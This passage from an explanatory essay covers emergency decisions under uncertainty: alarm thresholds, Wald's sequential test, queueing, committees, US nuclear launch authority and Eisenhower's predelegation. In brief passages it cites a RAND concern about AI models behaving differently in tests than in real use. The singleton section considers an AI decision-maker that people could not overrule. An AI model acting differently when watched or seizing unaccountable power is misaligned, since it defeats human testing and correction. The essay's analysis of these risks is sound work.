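The threshold for acting falls sharply if people have a holding action. Suppose a reversible step would prevent the whole harm and cause a loss of only 1 if the alarm were false. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The 9% probability after one alarm is well above that, so taking the step is better than doing nothing.

Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.91. In the table for waiting, a needless action now adds only 0.01, so waiting has an expected loss of about 0.10 + 0.0893*d*. Acting at once is therefore better when *d* exceeds about 9. When *d* is smaller, it is better to wait for the second sensor, even though a needless action adds little loss.

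Many holding actions only stop the harm while people check, and a full action has to follow if the threat proves real. If a needless full action still causes a loss of 100, taking the holding action and then consulting the second sensor has an expected loss of 0.91 + 1, or 1.91. Waiting for the sensor without the holding action has an expected loss of 1 + 0.0893*d*, so the holding action is better once *d* exceeds about 10. This threshold is nearly the same as before, even though the holding action now stops the harm only temporarily.

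Over 1,000 periods, people who took the small step at every alarm would take it needlessly about ten times, losing 10 in total, but would avoid nearly all of the loss of 100 that one real threat would cause on average. People who took the full action at every alarm would lose about 1,000, ten times as much as if they had ignored the sensor.

Dropping to the floor and sheltering under a desk is worth doing even if an earthquake alert may be false. Minson and colleagues call it essentially free because it takes a few seconds, and suggest that false alerts might even serve as drills. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, costs more than $250 million, and they say it may therefore be a poor use of earthquake warnings. At Camp Mystic, walking the girls uphill after the flash flood warning would have meant some lost sleep and perhaps a few falls in the dark, so it would have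 been the right decision even if the camp's director did not think a deadly flood was likely.

A step that seems to do little harm can become harmful when it is repeated. If each needless holding action caused a loss of 10 instead of 1, because people had stopped taking alarms seriously or work had to stop each time, the threshold would be 9.1%, and one alarm would not quite justify acting. The step must also be actually reversible, and lockdowns are only partly so.

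### Wald's sequential test

So far the decision-maker could wait for only one more reading. Often people can keep collecting readings, so they need a rule for when to stop. During the Second World War, the American statistician W. Allen Wallis and a naval officer, Captain Garret Schuyler, discussed how to compare two firing methods. Schuyler objected that a trial with a fixed number of rounds could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred that one method was obviously better. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the problem but didn't completely solve it, and they told Abraham Wald about it, according to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented Wald's solution.

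Wald's test keeps a running score called the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the readings so far would be if the threat were real with how probable they would be if it were not. After each new reading, people do one of three things:

- If the ratio has reached an upper threshold, they stop and act.
- If it has fallen to a lower threshold, they stop and stand down.
- If it is between the two, they take another reading.

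With the sensors in the example, an alarm is 99 times as probable when the threat is real as when it is not (0.99/0.01), so each alarm multiplies the ratio by 99 and each silence divides it by 99. An alarm and a silence cancel out, so the chance of a real threat depends only on how many more alarms than silences there have been. With a lead of one alarm, that chance is 9%, with a lead of two it is 91%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%.

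In Wald's original version, people set the thresholds by choosing which error rates they can accept. The upper threshold is roughly (1 − *β*)/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable rate of false alarms in quiet periods and *β* is the acceptable rate of missed threats. If both are 1%, the upper threshold is 99, and a single alarm is enough to act on. But in the example, the chance of a real threat after one alarm is only 9%. The error rates are correct, but they don't account for how rare threats are. To act only when a real threat is more likely than not, people must account for the initial odds of 999 to 1 against it by setting the upper threshold at 999, which takes two alarms to reach.

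The test uses few readings. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer on average. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* gives a simpler reason to prefer a flexible stopping point. A plan to take exactly 100 readings is itself a rigid sequential rule, so the best sequential rule cannot have a higher expected loss than the best fixed plan.

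#### How the cost of delay moves the thresholds

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* assigns a loss to acting needlessly, to wrongly standing down, and to each reading taken. In its main example, either error carries a loss of 25 and each reading a loss of 1.25. The best rule is then to act if the probability that action is needed is above 79%, stand down if it is below 26%, and take another reading in between. Starting from even odds, this takes 3.3 readings on average. Doubling the loss per reading moves the two thresholds closer together and reduces the average to 1.5 readings, but leads to more mistakes. When the loss per reading reaches about 4.2, more readings are no longer worthwhile, and the best rule is to decide at once, acting if the probability is above 50%.

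Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Doubling the loss from a false alarm raises the upper threshold from 79% to 90%. Doubling the loss from a missed alarm instead reduces the lower threshold from 26% to 12%. In both cases the average number of readings goes up, because avoiding a mistake is worth more. A larger possible catastrophe is therefore a reason to decide faster only if the harm from delay also grows.

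QuantEcon charges for every reading, whether or not the threat is real. In the two-sensor example, waiting does harm only when the threat is real, but the range in which it makes sense to wait narrows in much the same way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, in which one threshold separates doing nothing from testing and another separates testing from treating. With *M* = *F* = 100 and one more sensor to consult, these are the thresholds:

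| Harm done while waiting, *d* | Do nothing below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 66% |
| 90 | 9.2% | 52% |

Waiting is best when the probability is between the two thresholds in a row. The thresholds meet at 50% when *d* reaches about 99. After one alarm the probability is 9.02%, just below the lower threshold in the last row, so doing nothing is best there.

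The thresholds stay fixed as readings arrive only if the harm from delay stays the same. They move closer together as a hard deadline approaches. *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017) proves this for a decision-maker who must choose by a fixed time whether to use or discard a resource. At a probability of 70%, an official might reasonably ask for more evidence with an hour left but act with five minutes left.

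*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to build urgency into a test. It treats the test as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. The tester starts with one unit of money, and the bets are fair or unfavourable if nothing is wrong. If the tester raises the alarm only on reaching 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often they check. Testers usually choose the bets that make the money grow fastest in the long run. Clerico and colleagues instead assign a value to each possible moment of detection and choose the bets that maximise the expected value. The best bet depends only on the time and the money so far, not on the rest of the history.

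With this method, urgency changes the bets but not the limit on false alarms, so a tester in a hurry may miss more threats by the deadline. Under QuantEcon's rule, a decision-maker in a hurry accepts more false alarms and more missed threats. Which approach is better depends on whether a society can tolerate more false alarms in an emergency, as it probably can with flood sirens but cannot with missile launches.

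People seem to stop roughly as these models suggest, at least in simple games. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* reports an online task in which a pigeon's position on the screen showed the total evidence so far. Three groups of 60 players tended to decide when the evidence reached a limit. Officials in an emergency have to add up the evidence themselves, and the consequences of a mistake are much worse.

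### Where the model breaks down

#### Sensors with a common fault

The second alarm raised the probability of a real threat from 9% to 91% only because the two sensors' errors were independent. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from something that also sets off the second, such as a shared software error or a reflection that both register as a missile. After two alarms, the chance of a real threat is only 47%, and people should not act if a false alarm and a missed threat would cause equal losses. A third alarm from a sensor with the same weakness raises the chance only to 49%, and no number of further alarms from such sensors would take it past 50%.

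*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found that more agreement can reduce confidence. It modelled police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a small share of line-ups, a fault such as a conspicuous suspect leads each witness to pick the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups have this fault and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If one line-up in 10,000 has the fault, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because ten witnesses would rarely all agree in a line-up without the fault.

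The remedy is to add a different kind of sensor. American commanders check satellite warnings of missiles against radar, which is unlikely to share a fault in the satellites' heat detectors. But the same computers and tired staff may handle data from both, and people seldom know how often shared faults occur until one has happened.

#### Unknown base rates

The example also assumed that everyone knows how rare the threat is. For new hazards, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

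| Real threats | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 period in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 period in 10,000 | 1% | 49.5% |

With equal losses, two alarms justify acting in the first two rows and fall just short in the third. A holding action with a loss of 1 is clearly worthwhile after one alarm in the first two rows and makes almost no difference in the third. The case for steps with small losses depends less on an accurate base rate, which is another reason to prefer them when a hazard is new.

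The record gives a rough starting probability even for a disaster that has never happened. A standard calculation gives an event that has not occurred in *n* periods a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next one. After 80 years without a nuclear attack, the figure for the following year would be 1 in 82. This treats all 80 years as alike and ignores everything else people know about the countries involved. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) extends the calculation to cases where people learn about events from reports of unknown reliability. A long run of consistent ordinary reports suggests that the source is reliable. After one report of the unprecedented event, its probability therefore approaches 50% as the record gets longer, whereas the simple calculation would take it towards zero. This would not make the first alarm in the example more credible, because everyone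 there already knows that the sensor is wrong in 1% of quiet periods.

#### Losses that people cannot price

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*, so people can set it without putting a price on a death or a lost city. They don't need an exact ratio either. After one alarm in the example, someone who thinks a missed threat is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should both act. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them thought the ratio was below about ten.

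People with the same evidence can have different thresholds for acting because they value the outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a patient's own values to the formula for blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who minds a given harm from bleeding twice as much as another patient does has a threshold twice as high. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold also changes as a patient gets better or worse, because withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. It also reports that researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure these thresholds.

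Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. A flood planner might reduce *M* because the river may not reach the houses, and then multiply *M* by the probability that the river reaches them. That would make acting look much less worthwhile than it is.

The formula gives little help when both errors could be catastrophic. If someone treats *M* as infinite, the threshold is zero, and the faintest signal would justify any action that risks only a finite loss. If they treat both losses as infinite, there is no threshold. In the dispute about launching nuclear missiles on warning, the formula cannot settle the threshold for planners who disagree about how many submarines would survive, because they will also disagree about *M*.

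#### Opponents who fake signals

Unlike a storm or a virus, a human opponent can set off a sensor deliberately. Suppose an opponent fakes signals that set off both sensors in one quiet period in 1,000, about as often as real threats occur. The chance that two alarms indicate a real threat then falls from 91% to 47%. The sensors work as well as before, but their past error rates no longer show how likely an alarm is to be real, because the opponent can start faking signals at any time.

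An opponent may want to provoke a needless and damaging action, or to cause so many false alarms that people raise their threshold and miss the real attack. Holding actions that do little damage protect against the first aim but not fully against the second. If responding to each faked alarm does 1 unit of damage, a hundred of them do as much damage as one missed threat. An opponent can also hide a real threat, so a quiet sensor is weaker evidence of safety than its 99% detection rate implies. The RAND study of AI emergencies raised a related worry about models that behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A thousand tests that found no problem with such a model would be much less reassuring than a thousand normal readings from a river gauge.

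## What a single decision-maker can and cannot do

The threshold rule gives the same answer whoever applies it, but who applies it affects how soon the answer comes and how often it is wrong. Suppose one person makes the emergency decisions for a county, a country or the whole world, and wants only the best outcome for everyone affected.

### What unity saves

A single decision-maker can act without waiting for anyone else to agree. Suppose five officials, working independently, must all agree before anyone acts. Each takes ten minutes on average to reach a view, with many short times and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). Together they would take about 23 minutes on average, because they have to wait for the slowest. If each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a necessary action, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it.

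A single decision-maker gives a single set of orders. Two commanders of equal rank may send the same fire engine to different streets, and the crew then loses time working out which order to follow.

A benevolent ruler saves less time on bargaining than it seems, because the fair comparison is with a group of equally benevolent officials. Officials who wanted only the best outcome would not obstruct decisions in the way Hamilton feared, or trade their consent for favours. They would still disagree about the facts and need time to exchange views, but they would decide faster than an ordinary quarrelling committee.

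Unity doesn't guarantee a quick decision either, as Thomas Bloodworth's hesitation during the fire of 1666 shows.

### Reports still have to travel

A person in charge can act only on the information that has arrived. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among the people who are there. For example, a counsellor at Camp Mystic who could see the water rising knew something that no county official did. Hayek pointed out that a central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, in ways that may matter greatly to the decision. He therefore wanted people familiar with the circumstances to make the final decisions.

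He was writing about economies, though, where people on the spot can learn from prices what is happening elsewhere. People at a camp can't use prices to find out how much rain has fallen upstream, so his argument for local decisions is weaker in a flood than in a market.

Even if people send everything they know to the centre, somebody has to read and combine the reports while the river keeps rising. A larger staff shortens this delay but cannot remove it. Suppose sixteen districts send reports, and combining two reports into one takes five minutes. One official needs 75 minutes to combine them all. Eight aides working at the same time can do it in four rounds, or 20 minutes. With sixty-four districts and enough aides, it takes 30 minutes.

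Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied this problem for firms that must estimate a total, such as the demand from many sales offices, from figures that keep changing. Pooling the figures for one central decision can force a firm to use older information than a smaller firm would. But pooling also lets independent surprises partly cancel out, and news from one place may help predict another, as London's early COVID-19 cases could have warned the rest of England. A large organisation can also combine fresh figures from some places with older ones from others. In some of their cases centralisation is better at any size, but in others the delay makes it worse once the firm is large enough. They wrote that there was little empirical research on this beyond case studies.

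Dividing the reading among several people does not necessarily save time, because people who are processing one another's messages are not processing new data (van Zandt 1999, *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*). Dividing the decisions may work better. According to *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, calculation time alone can favour separate decisions, even if communication takes no time or resources. England's regions, for instance, might have done better with separate lockdown dates in March 2020.

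### Alarms in a queue

One person can also deal with only so many alarms. Suppose alarms arrive at random and each decision takes ten minutes on average, again with an exponential distribution. The decision-maker handles them one at a time in order of arrival and never takes a break, and no alarm drops out of the queue. Let *λ* be the average number of alarms per hour and *μ* the number of decisions a fully busy person makes in an hour, which is 6 here. Over the long run, the average time from an alarm to its decision, in hours, is

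1/(*μ* − *λ*)

With 3 alarms an hour, this is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. With 5 an hour, it is a full hour.

| Alarms per hour | Share of time one person is busy | Average time to a decision, one person | Average time, two people sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 120 minutes | 12.7 minutes |
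| 6 | 100% | grows without limit | 13.3 minutes |

At 5 alarms an hour, the decision-maker is still idle for a sixth of the time. Waits are long because alarms sometimes come close together, and the decision-maker can't use earlier idle time to handle them. Adding a second person with the same authority reduces the average wait for a decision from 60 minutes to 12. To match that alone, the first person would have to decide in six minutes instead of ten.

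These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every decision took exactly ten minutes, the average time to settle an alarm at 5 alarms an hour would be 35 minutes instead of 60. But real emergencies may well be worse than the model predicts, because one failure often sets off others. If twelve alarms arrived together, the last would take two hours to settle.

The decision-maker could deal with urgent alarms first. If one alarm in five is urgent and may interrupt the rest, urgent alarms take 12 minutes on average, including any wait, and the others take 72. But someone has to recognise the urgent ones before the decision-maker has looked at them, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June 2026.

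### Asleep, cut off or dead

The queue model did not account for the decision-maker being absent. In Kerr County, none of the three top officials was available in the first hours of the flood.

If people can reach the decision-maker in time in 95% of emergencies, one emergency in twenty gets no decision. A deputy who is equally easy to reach reduces this to one in 400 if the two absences are unrelated, but a bomb, a blackout or a flood at four in the morning could easily make both people unreachable. The deputy also needs a rule for when to take over, because stepping in too early creates a second source of orders, and waiting for proof that the decision-maker is dead may take too long.

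The 25th Amendment to the American Constitution covers a president who is alive but unable to serve. The Common Dreams opinion piece *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* describes the procedure. If the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet declare in writing that the president cannot do the job, the vice president takes over immediately. If the president objects, the vice president and Cabinet have four days to respond, and Congress has 21 days to settle the dispute by a two-thirds vote in both houses. The vice president and Cabinet would be very unlikely to notice the problem and collect the signatures while missiles were in the air.

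### One judge or several

A well-meaning person who is awake and informed can still be wrong. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) examined how an organisation's structure changes the errors it makes. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus approve it in turn, while in their polyarchy either of two firms can take it up. If each bureau or firm approves a given project with probability *q*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *q*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

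In an emergency, approving means acting on a warning. Suppose that each judge acts on 10% of false warnings and ignores 10% of real ones, and that the judges' errors are independent.

| Who must agree | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two judges | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two judges | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three judges | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The best arrangement depends on *p*, *M* and *F* from the threshold rule, where *p* is now the probability that the threat is real before the judges look at it. Letting either judge act is better than requiring both to agree when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected loss with one judge is exactly halfway between the losses with these two arrangements, so the better of them is always at least as good as a single judge. A majority of three judges is better than all of these unless one of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*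 is more than nine times the other. In that case, it is better to let either judge act if *pM* is larger, as it might be for flood sirens, and to require both if (1 − *p*)*F* is larger, as it might be for nuclear missiles.

Adding judges does not necessarily slow a decision. Suppose three judges start together and vote without discussion, each taking ten minutes on average with the same exponential distribution. Two matching votes arrive after about ten minutes on average, as fast as one judge would decide. When two judges must both approve an action, approval takes about 15 minutes on average. Extra judges also use up attention, because three people studying the same alarm cannot handle three different ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, count this extra time among the drawbacks of committees, though they think people accept it because groups avoid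 some of the worst errors.

Judges who influence one another lose much of this advantage. If the second judge copies the first half the time, the false-alarm rate when both must agree rises from 1% to 5.5%.

Rulers also differ in ability. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a society to an investor who can give all the money to one manager or divide it among several who work independently. If the managers come at random from the same pool, the average return is the same either way, but results vary more with one manager. With nine, the typical deviation from the average is a third as large. Sah accepts that a centralised society may do very well under an able ruler, but one bad ruler can push it so low that recovery takes many years. Giving one person the decisions about catastrophes carries this risk even if every candidate is benevolent.

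Much depends on the choice of ruler, and Sah doubts that even careful selection can do enough to secure a good one, because candidates learn how to pass the tests and nobody can fully foresee which abilities will be useful later. His examples of careful selection are imperial China's examinations for officials and the rigorous selection of Britain's colonial civil servants.

### Sole authority over American nuclear weapons

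The U.S. president is "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons", according to a Pentagon handbook quoted in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask the defence secretary and other advisers for advice during the emergency call that follows a warning, but does not have to take it. To order a launch, the president uses identification codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and sends the order through the "nuclear football", a case that travels with the president. The advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service reports that the network supporting this process may include 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and has to keep working during and after an attack.

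A US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress. At his 2016 confirmation hearing to head Strategic Command, General John Hyten said that his job would be to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay with the president. Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but none has a formal veto, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*. A missile crew would find it hard to act on that duty, since it would have a few minutes to judge an order without knowing the reasons for it. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had stopped Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes. Nobody has verified this, and the White House called it false.

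The main argument for sole authority is speed. If missiles were half an hour away, a president who had to find a second official might lose the chance to launch before they landed, and an enemy who expected this might be more willing to attack. Sole authority also leaves the decision with an elected civilian, so generals cannot start a nuclear war by themselves unless a president has delegated that power to them in advance.

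In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues that nuclear weapons one person can launch violate the Constitution. She argues that Congress has the power to declare war so that an assembly must deliberate first, and that these weapons take the decision away from Congress and from citizens. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she rejects the idea that emergencies leave no room for thought. People trained in CPR, for example, have done much of their thinking beforehand. Scarry wants to eliminate nuclear weapons because she thinks they are incompatible with democratic government. Someone who accepts her constitutional argument but thinks disarmament is too dangerous while other countries keep their weapons has a reason to consider requiring a second consent for a launch.

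Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced a bill of this kind several times since 2017. It would bar the government from spending money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes text from the bill that counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Read literally, this would cover a launch on warning, because no enemy warhead would have exploded yet, so the bill would restrict the response for which speed matters most. Another proposal, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require an additional certification in some situations.

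Opponents of these bills reply that the existing system allows rapid decisions in a crisis. This objection is serious if missiles are already on their way, but much weaker for a war the United States would start, because the president would choose when to start it and could usually wait a day for an answer. The hard case is a strike meant to destroy weapons an enemy is about to fire.

Requiring a second person's consent also means that person must be reachable. Blair reports that senior advisers sometimes miss the conference call, a problem that named deputies would reduce. The second person might also make the same mistakes as the president. A defence secretary whom the president appointed, and who hears the same warning on the same call, would probably be fooled by the same false alarm. Such a person would be more useful as a check on a confused or impulsive president.

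The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* noted that it is legally unresolved whether Congress may place any limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. Sirota thinks the Markey–Lieu bill avoids much of this dispute by relying on Congress's control of spending.

The president still had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons in April 2026, during the war with Iran, IBTimes UK reported. The latest version of the Markey–Lieu bill, from January 2025, had 33 co-sponsors across both houses but had received no hearing when Common Dreams wrote about it. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that more than 200 organisations urged Congress in November to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. Later that month the Senate voted 48 to 51 against a resolution to withdraw American forces from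 the war, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. The resolution would not have changed who can launch nuclear weapons.

### Whether concentrated governments act faster

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare governments that faced the same threat within a few months. In *Authoritarianism vs. democracy*, Biondo, Brosio and colleagues (2020) ran a computer simulation of political decisions in 20 countries and looked at when 143 real countries locked down.

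In the simulation, 500 points on a square represent politicians' opinions. At each step, every point moves to the average of the opinions close enough to influence it. A country's press freedom score determines how many of the opinions take part. In democracies, the points first settle into several clusters, which represent a debate, and then the simulation forces them together into one decision. In authoritarian countries, they go straight to a single decision. The authoritarian countries and Turkey decided in 4.5 to 5.9 steps, compared with 11.5 to 15.5 for the democracies. Adding pressure from an emergency made the democracies slightly faster, but they were still clearly slower than the other countries.

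The model by Biondo and colleagues is weak evidence that dictatorships are faster, because they built it so that dictatorships skip the debate. Nobody knows how many hours each step in the model represents. The model does show that more democracy need not mean more delay, since Sweden and Finland had the highest democracy scores and were the fastest democracies.

Biondo and colleagues conclude that pluralism does not necessarily make a country worse at managing emergencies. They base this partly on a ratio that divides the average distance between people's opinions and the final decision by the time taken, and they treat a low ratio as good. But a country that halved its decision time and changed nothing else would double its ratio and look worse. Their simulation also contains no virus, so it cannot show whether the faster decisions were right.

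The real data measure the time from each country's first confirmed case to its lockdown. During the first 50 days, full democracies locked down later than other countries. Hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, were the quickest, ahead of fully authoritarian ones. The differences later shrank, but full democracies remained the slowest. This suggests that democracy brought some delay, but the comparison doesn't account for differences in testing or warning time. A country that tested little would find its first case late and so seem to react quickly, and a country that the virus reached later had more warning from abroad. An early lockdown is also not necessarily the best response.

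Autocracies responded to COVID-19 very differently. China locked down millions of people in the early months, and Venezuela imposed strict measures while it had few cases. In Belarus, which Biondo and colleagues call the most autocratic regime in Europe, restaurants and cinemas were still open and the football league was still playing in late April 2020. Turkmenistan held mass sporting events. India, a democracy, imposed very strict measures. A ruler with concentrated authority could act quickly, but one who did not believe in the danger could also keep everyone else from acting.

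Research on earlier outbreaks is divided too. One study that Biondo and colleagues review found that China responded successfully to the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 while democratic Taiwan failed. Another argues that autocratic governments respond late because they fail to understand what an epidemic will do to their people. In Britain, the governments that left decisions to a few ministers were no faster in March 2020 than the one whose Cabinet mostly decided by consensus. The evidence supports a modest advantage in imposing lockdowns for governments that concentrate power, but not a general advantage in handling emergencies.

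### Bostrom's singleton and an AI in charge

The most complete single decision-maker would have authority over the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he explains that a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and that it would be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could still be slow, since a world parliament could take weeks to reach a decision.

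A government with authority over everyone involved would, however, remove the delays that arise when each party waits for the others to act, because it could order them all to move at once. Examples of such delays include Britain's reluctance to be the first to abandon containment in March 2020 and an AI company's reluctance to slow down alone.

An AI in that role could also read and decide faster. It would not sleep, and it could study thousands of reports at once. If it took six seconds over each decision instead of ten minutes, five alarms an hour would rarely form a queue. It might also make fewer arithmetic mistakes, such as miscalculating an epidemic's doubling time.

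An AI decision-maker would still face other delays. Infected people do not show symptoms at once, and a laboratory needs time to test a sample. In early March 2020 an AI prime minister would have had the same shortage of tests as Boris Johnson, though it might have drawn better conclusions from the few results. Nurses would still have to give vaccinations, campers would have to walk uphill, and people who did not trust the AI might refuse to follow its orders. In a missile attack the AI could use the president's seven minutes better, but the radars would still need about fifteen minutes to confirm the launch.

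Its errors would also be harder to catch. Copies of the same AI could vote on each decision, but they would probably share the same faults, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Sah's point about volatility applies even more strongly to a singleton, because no other government would be trying a different policy.

People would have to establish that the AI was benevolent and competent before giving it this power, because an AI that decided in seconds would leave them no time to check its motives during the emergency, and by Bostrom's definition they could not overrule it afterwards. Locke worried about what a good prince's successors would do with the same powers. An AI that never died would have no successors, so that worry would not apply, but people living under a bad one could not hope for a better successor.

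Tests could provide only part of the assurance needed. If an AI handled 1,000 simulated emergencies without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and that limit holds only if the AI would behave the same way with real power. People could start by letting an AI take small, reversible steps and checking the results. A good record would justify letting it take more of them, but would be weak evidence of how it would use power that nobody could take back.

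## Authorising others to act in advance

A president with sole authority over nuclear weapons can still authorise commanders in advance to use them if they lose contact with Washington. Anyone who delegates authority like this has to decide five things, which the table illustrates for an imaginary county.

| Part | Question | The county's flood alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Who may act? | The dispatcher on duty |
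| Trigger | When? | A fire chief reports water over a road |
| Scope | How far may they go? | A phone alert to homes near the river, but no evacuation order |
| Duration | For how long? | Until the emergency director joins the call |
| Report | What must they tell others afterwards? | A call to the director at once and a written account the next day |

A gap in one part of an advance authorisation can undermine the rest. A dispatcher who doesn't know how far their authority extends may ask for permission anyway, or may send a whole town onto flooded roads.

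Delegation saves the time it takes for a report to reach someone with authority and for an order to come back. That delay was one minute in Kerr County and at least thirteen minutes for the controllers tracking United 93. A delegate near the scene may also know things that never reach the centre, as Hayek argued.

The disadvantage is that more people can act on a false alarm. Several delegates who may each act alone work like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. If three delegates had the same independent 10% error rates as the judges compared earlier, all three would miss a real threat only 0.1% of the time, but at least one would act on a false threat 27% of the time. A delegate may also disobey and use the power when the person who delegated it would have refused.

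### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement called predelegation. He started with air defence weapons in April 1956. In May 1957 he signed a wider authorisation, but it could not take effect until he approved detailed instructions, which he did in late 1959.

His reason was that a Soviet attack might cut communications or kill him. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that the vice president and other successors might be dead too, and that few of them would have been ready to run a nuclear war. If nobody with authority was left to order retaliation, an enemy might hope to win by striking Washington first. They prefer predelegation to a plan that passes command automatically to the next officer in line. Such a plan could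 produce several "presidents" at once as radio links failed and recovered, and the Supreme Court might not accept it.

#### The conditions

Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held the authority at various times between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower resisted delegating to lower-ranking commanders. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

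*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, allowed the head of the Strategic Air Command to use this authority only if there was an attack of a specified kind and "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a specific decision by the president or a lawful stand-in. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president again. A draft from February 1957 also required commanders to report any use to the president immediately and to use no more weapons than necessary, according to Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*.

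The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a memo that national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Lyndon Johnson, gives the clearest account of the scope of this advance authority. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson had approved updated instructions that March that were essentially the same as Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What the commander may attack |
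|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
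| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union |

Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. This pattern fits the threshold rule, since a needless explosion high over the ocean is a much smaller loss than a needless attack on a city. Feaver and Geers add that defensive weapons are useful only for the very short time before the attackers arrive. But they point out that many of these weapons would have exploded over the United States and Canada.

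The authorisation in the last row allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons first. Burr writes that the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional ones.

#### What worried Eisenhower and his staff

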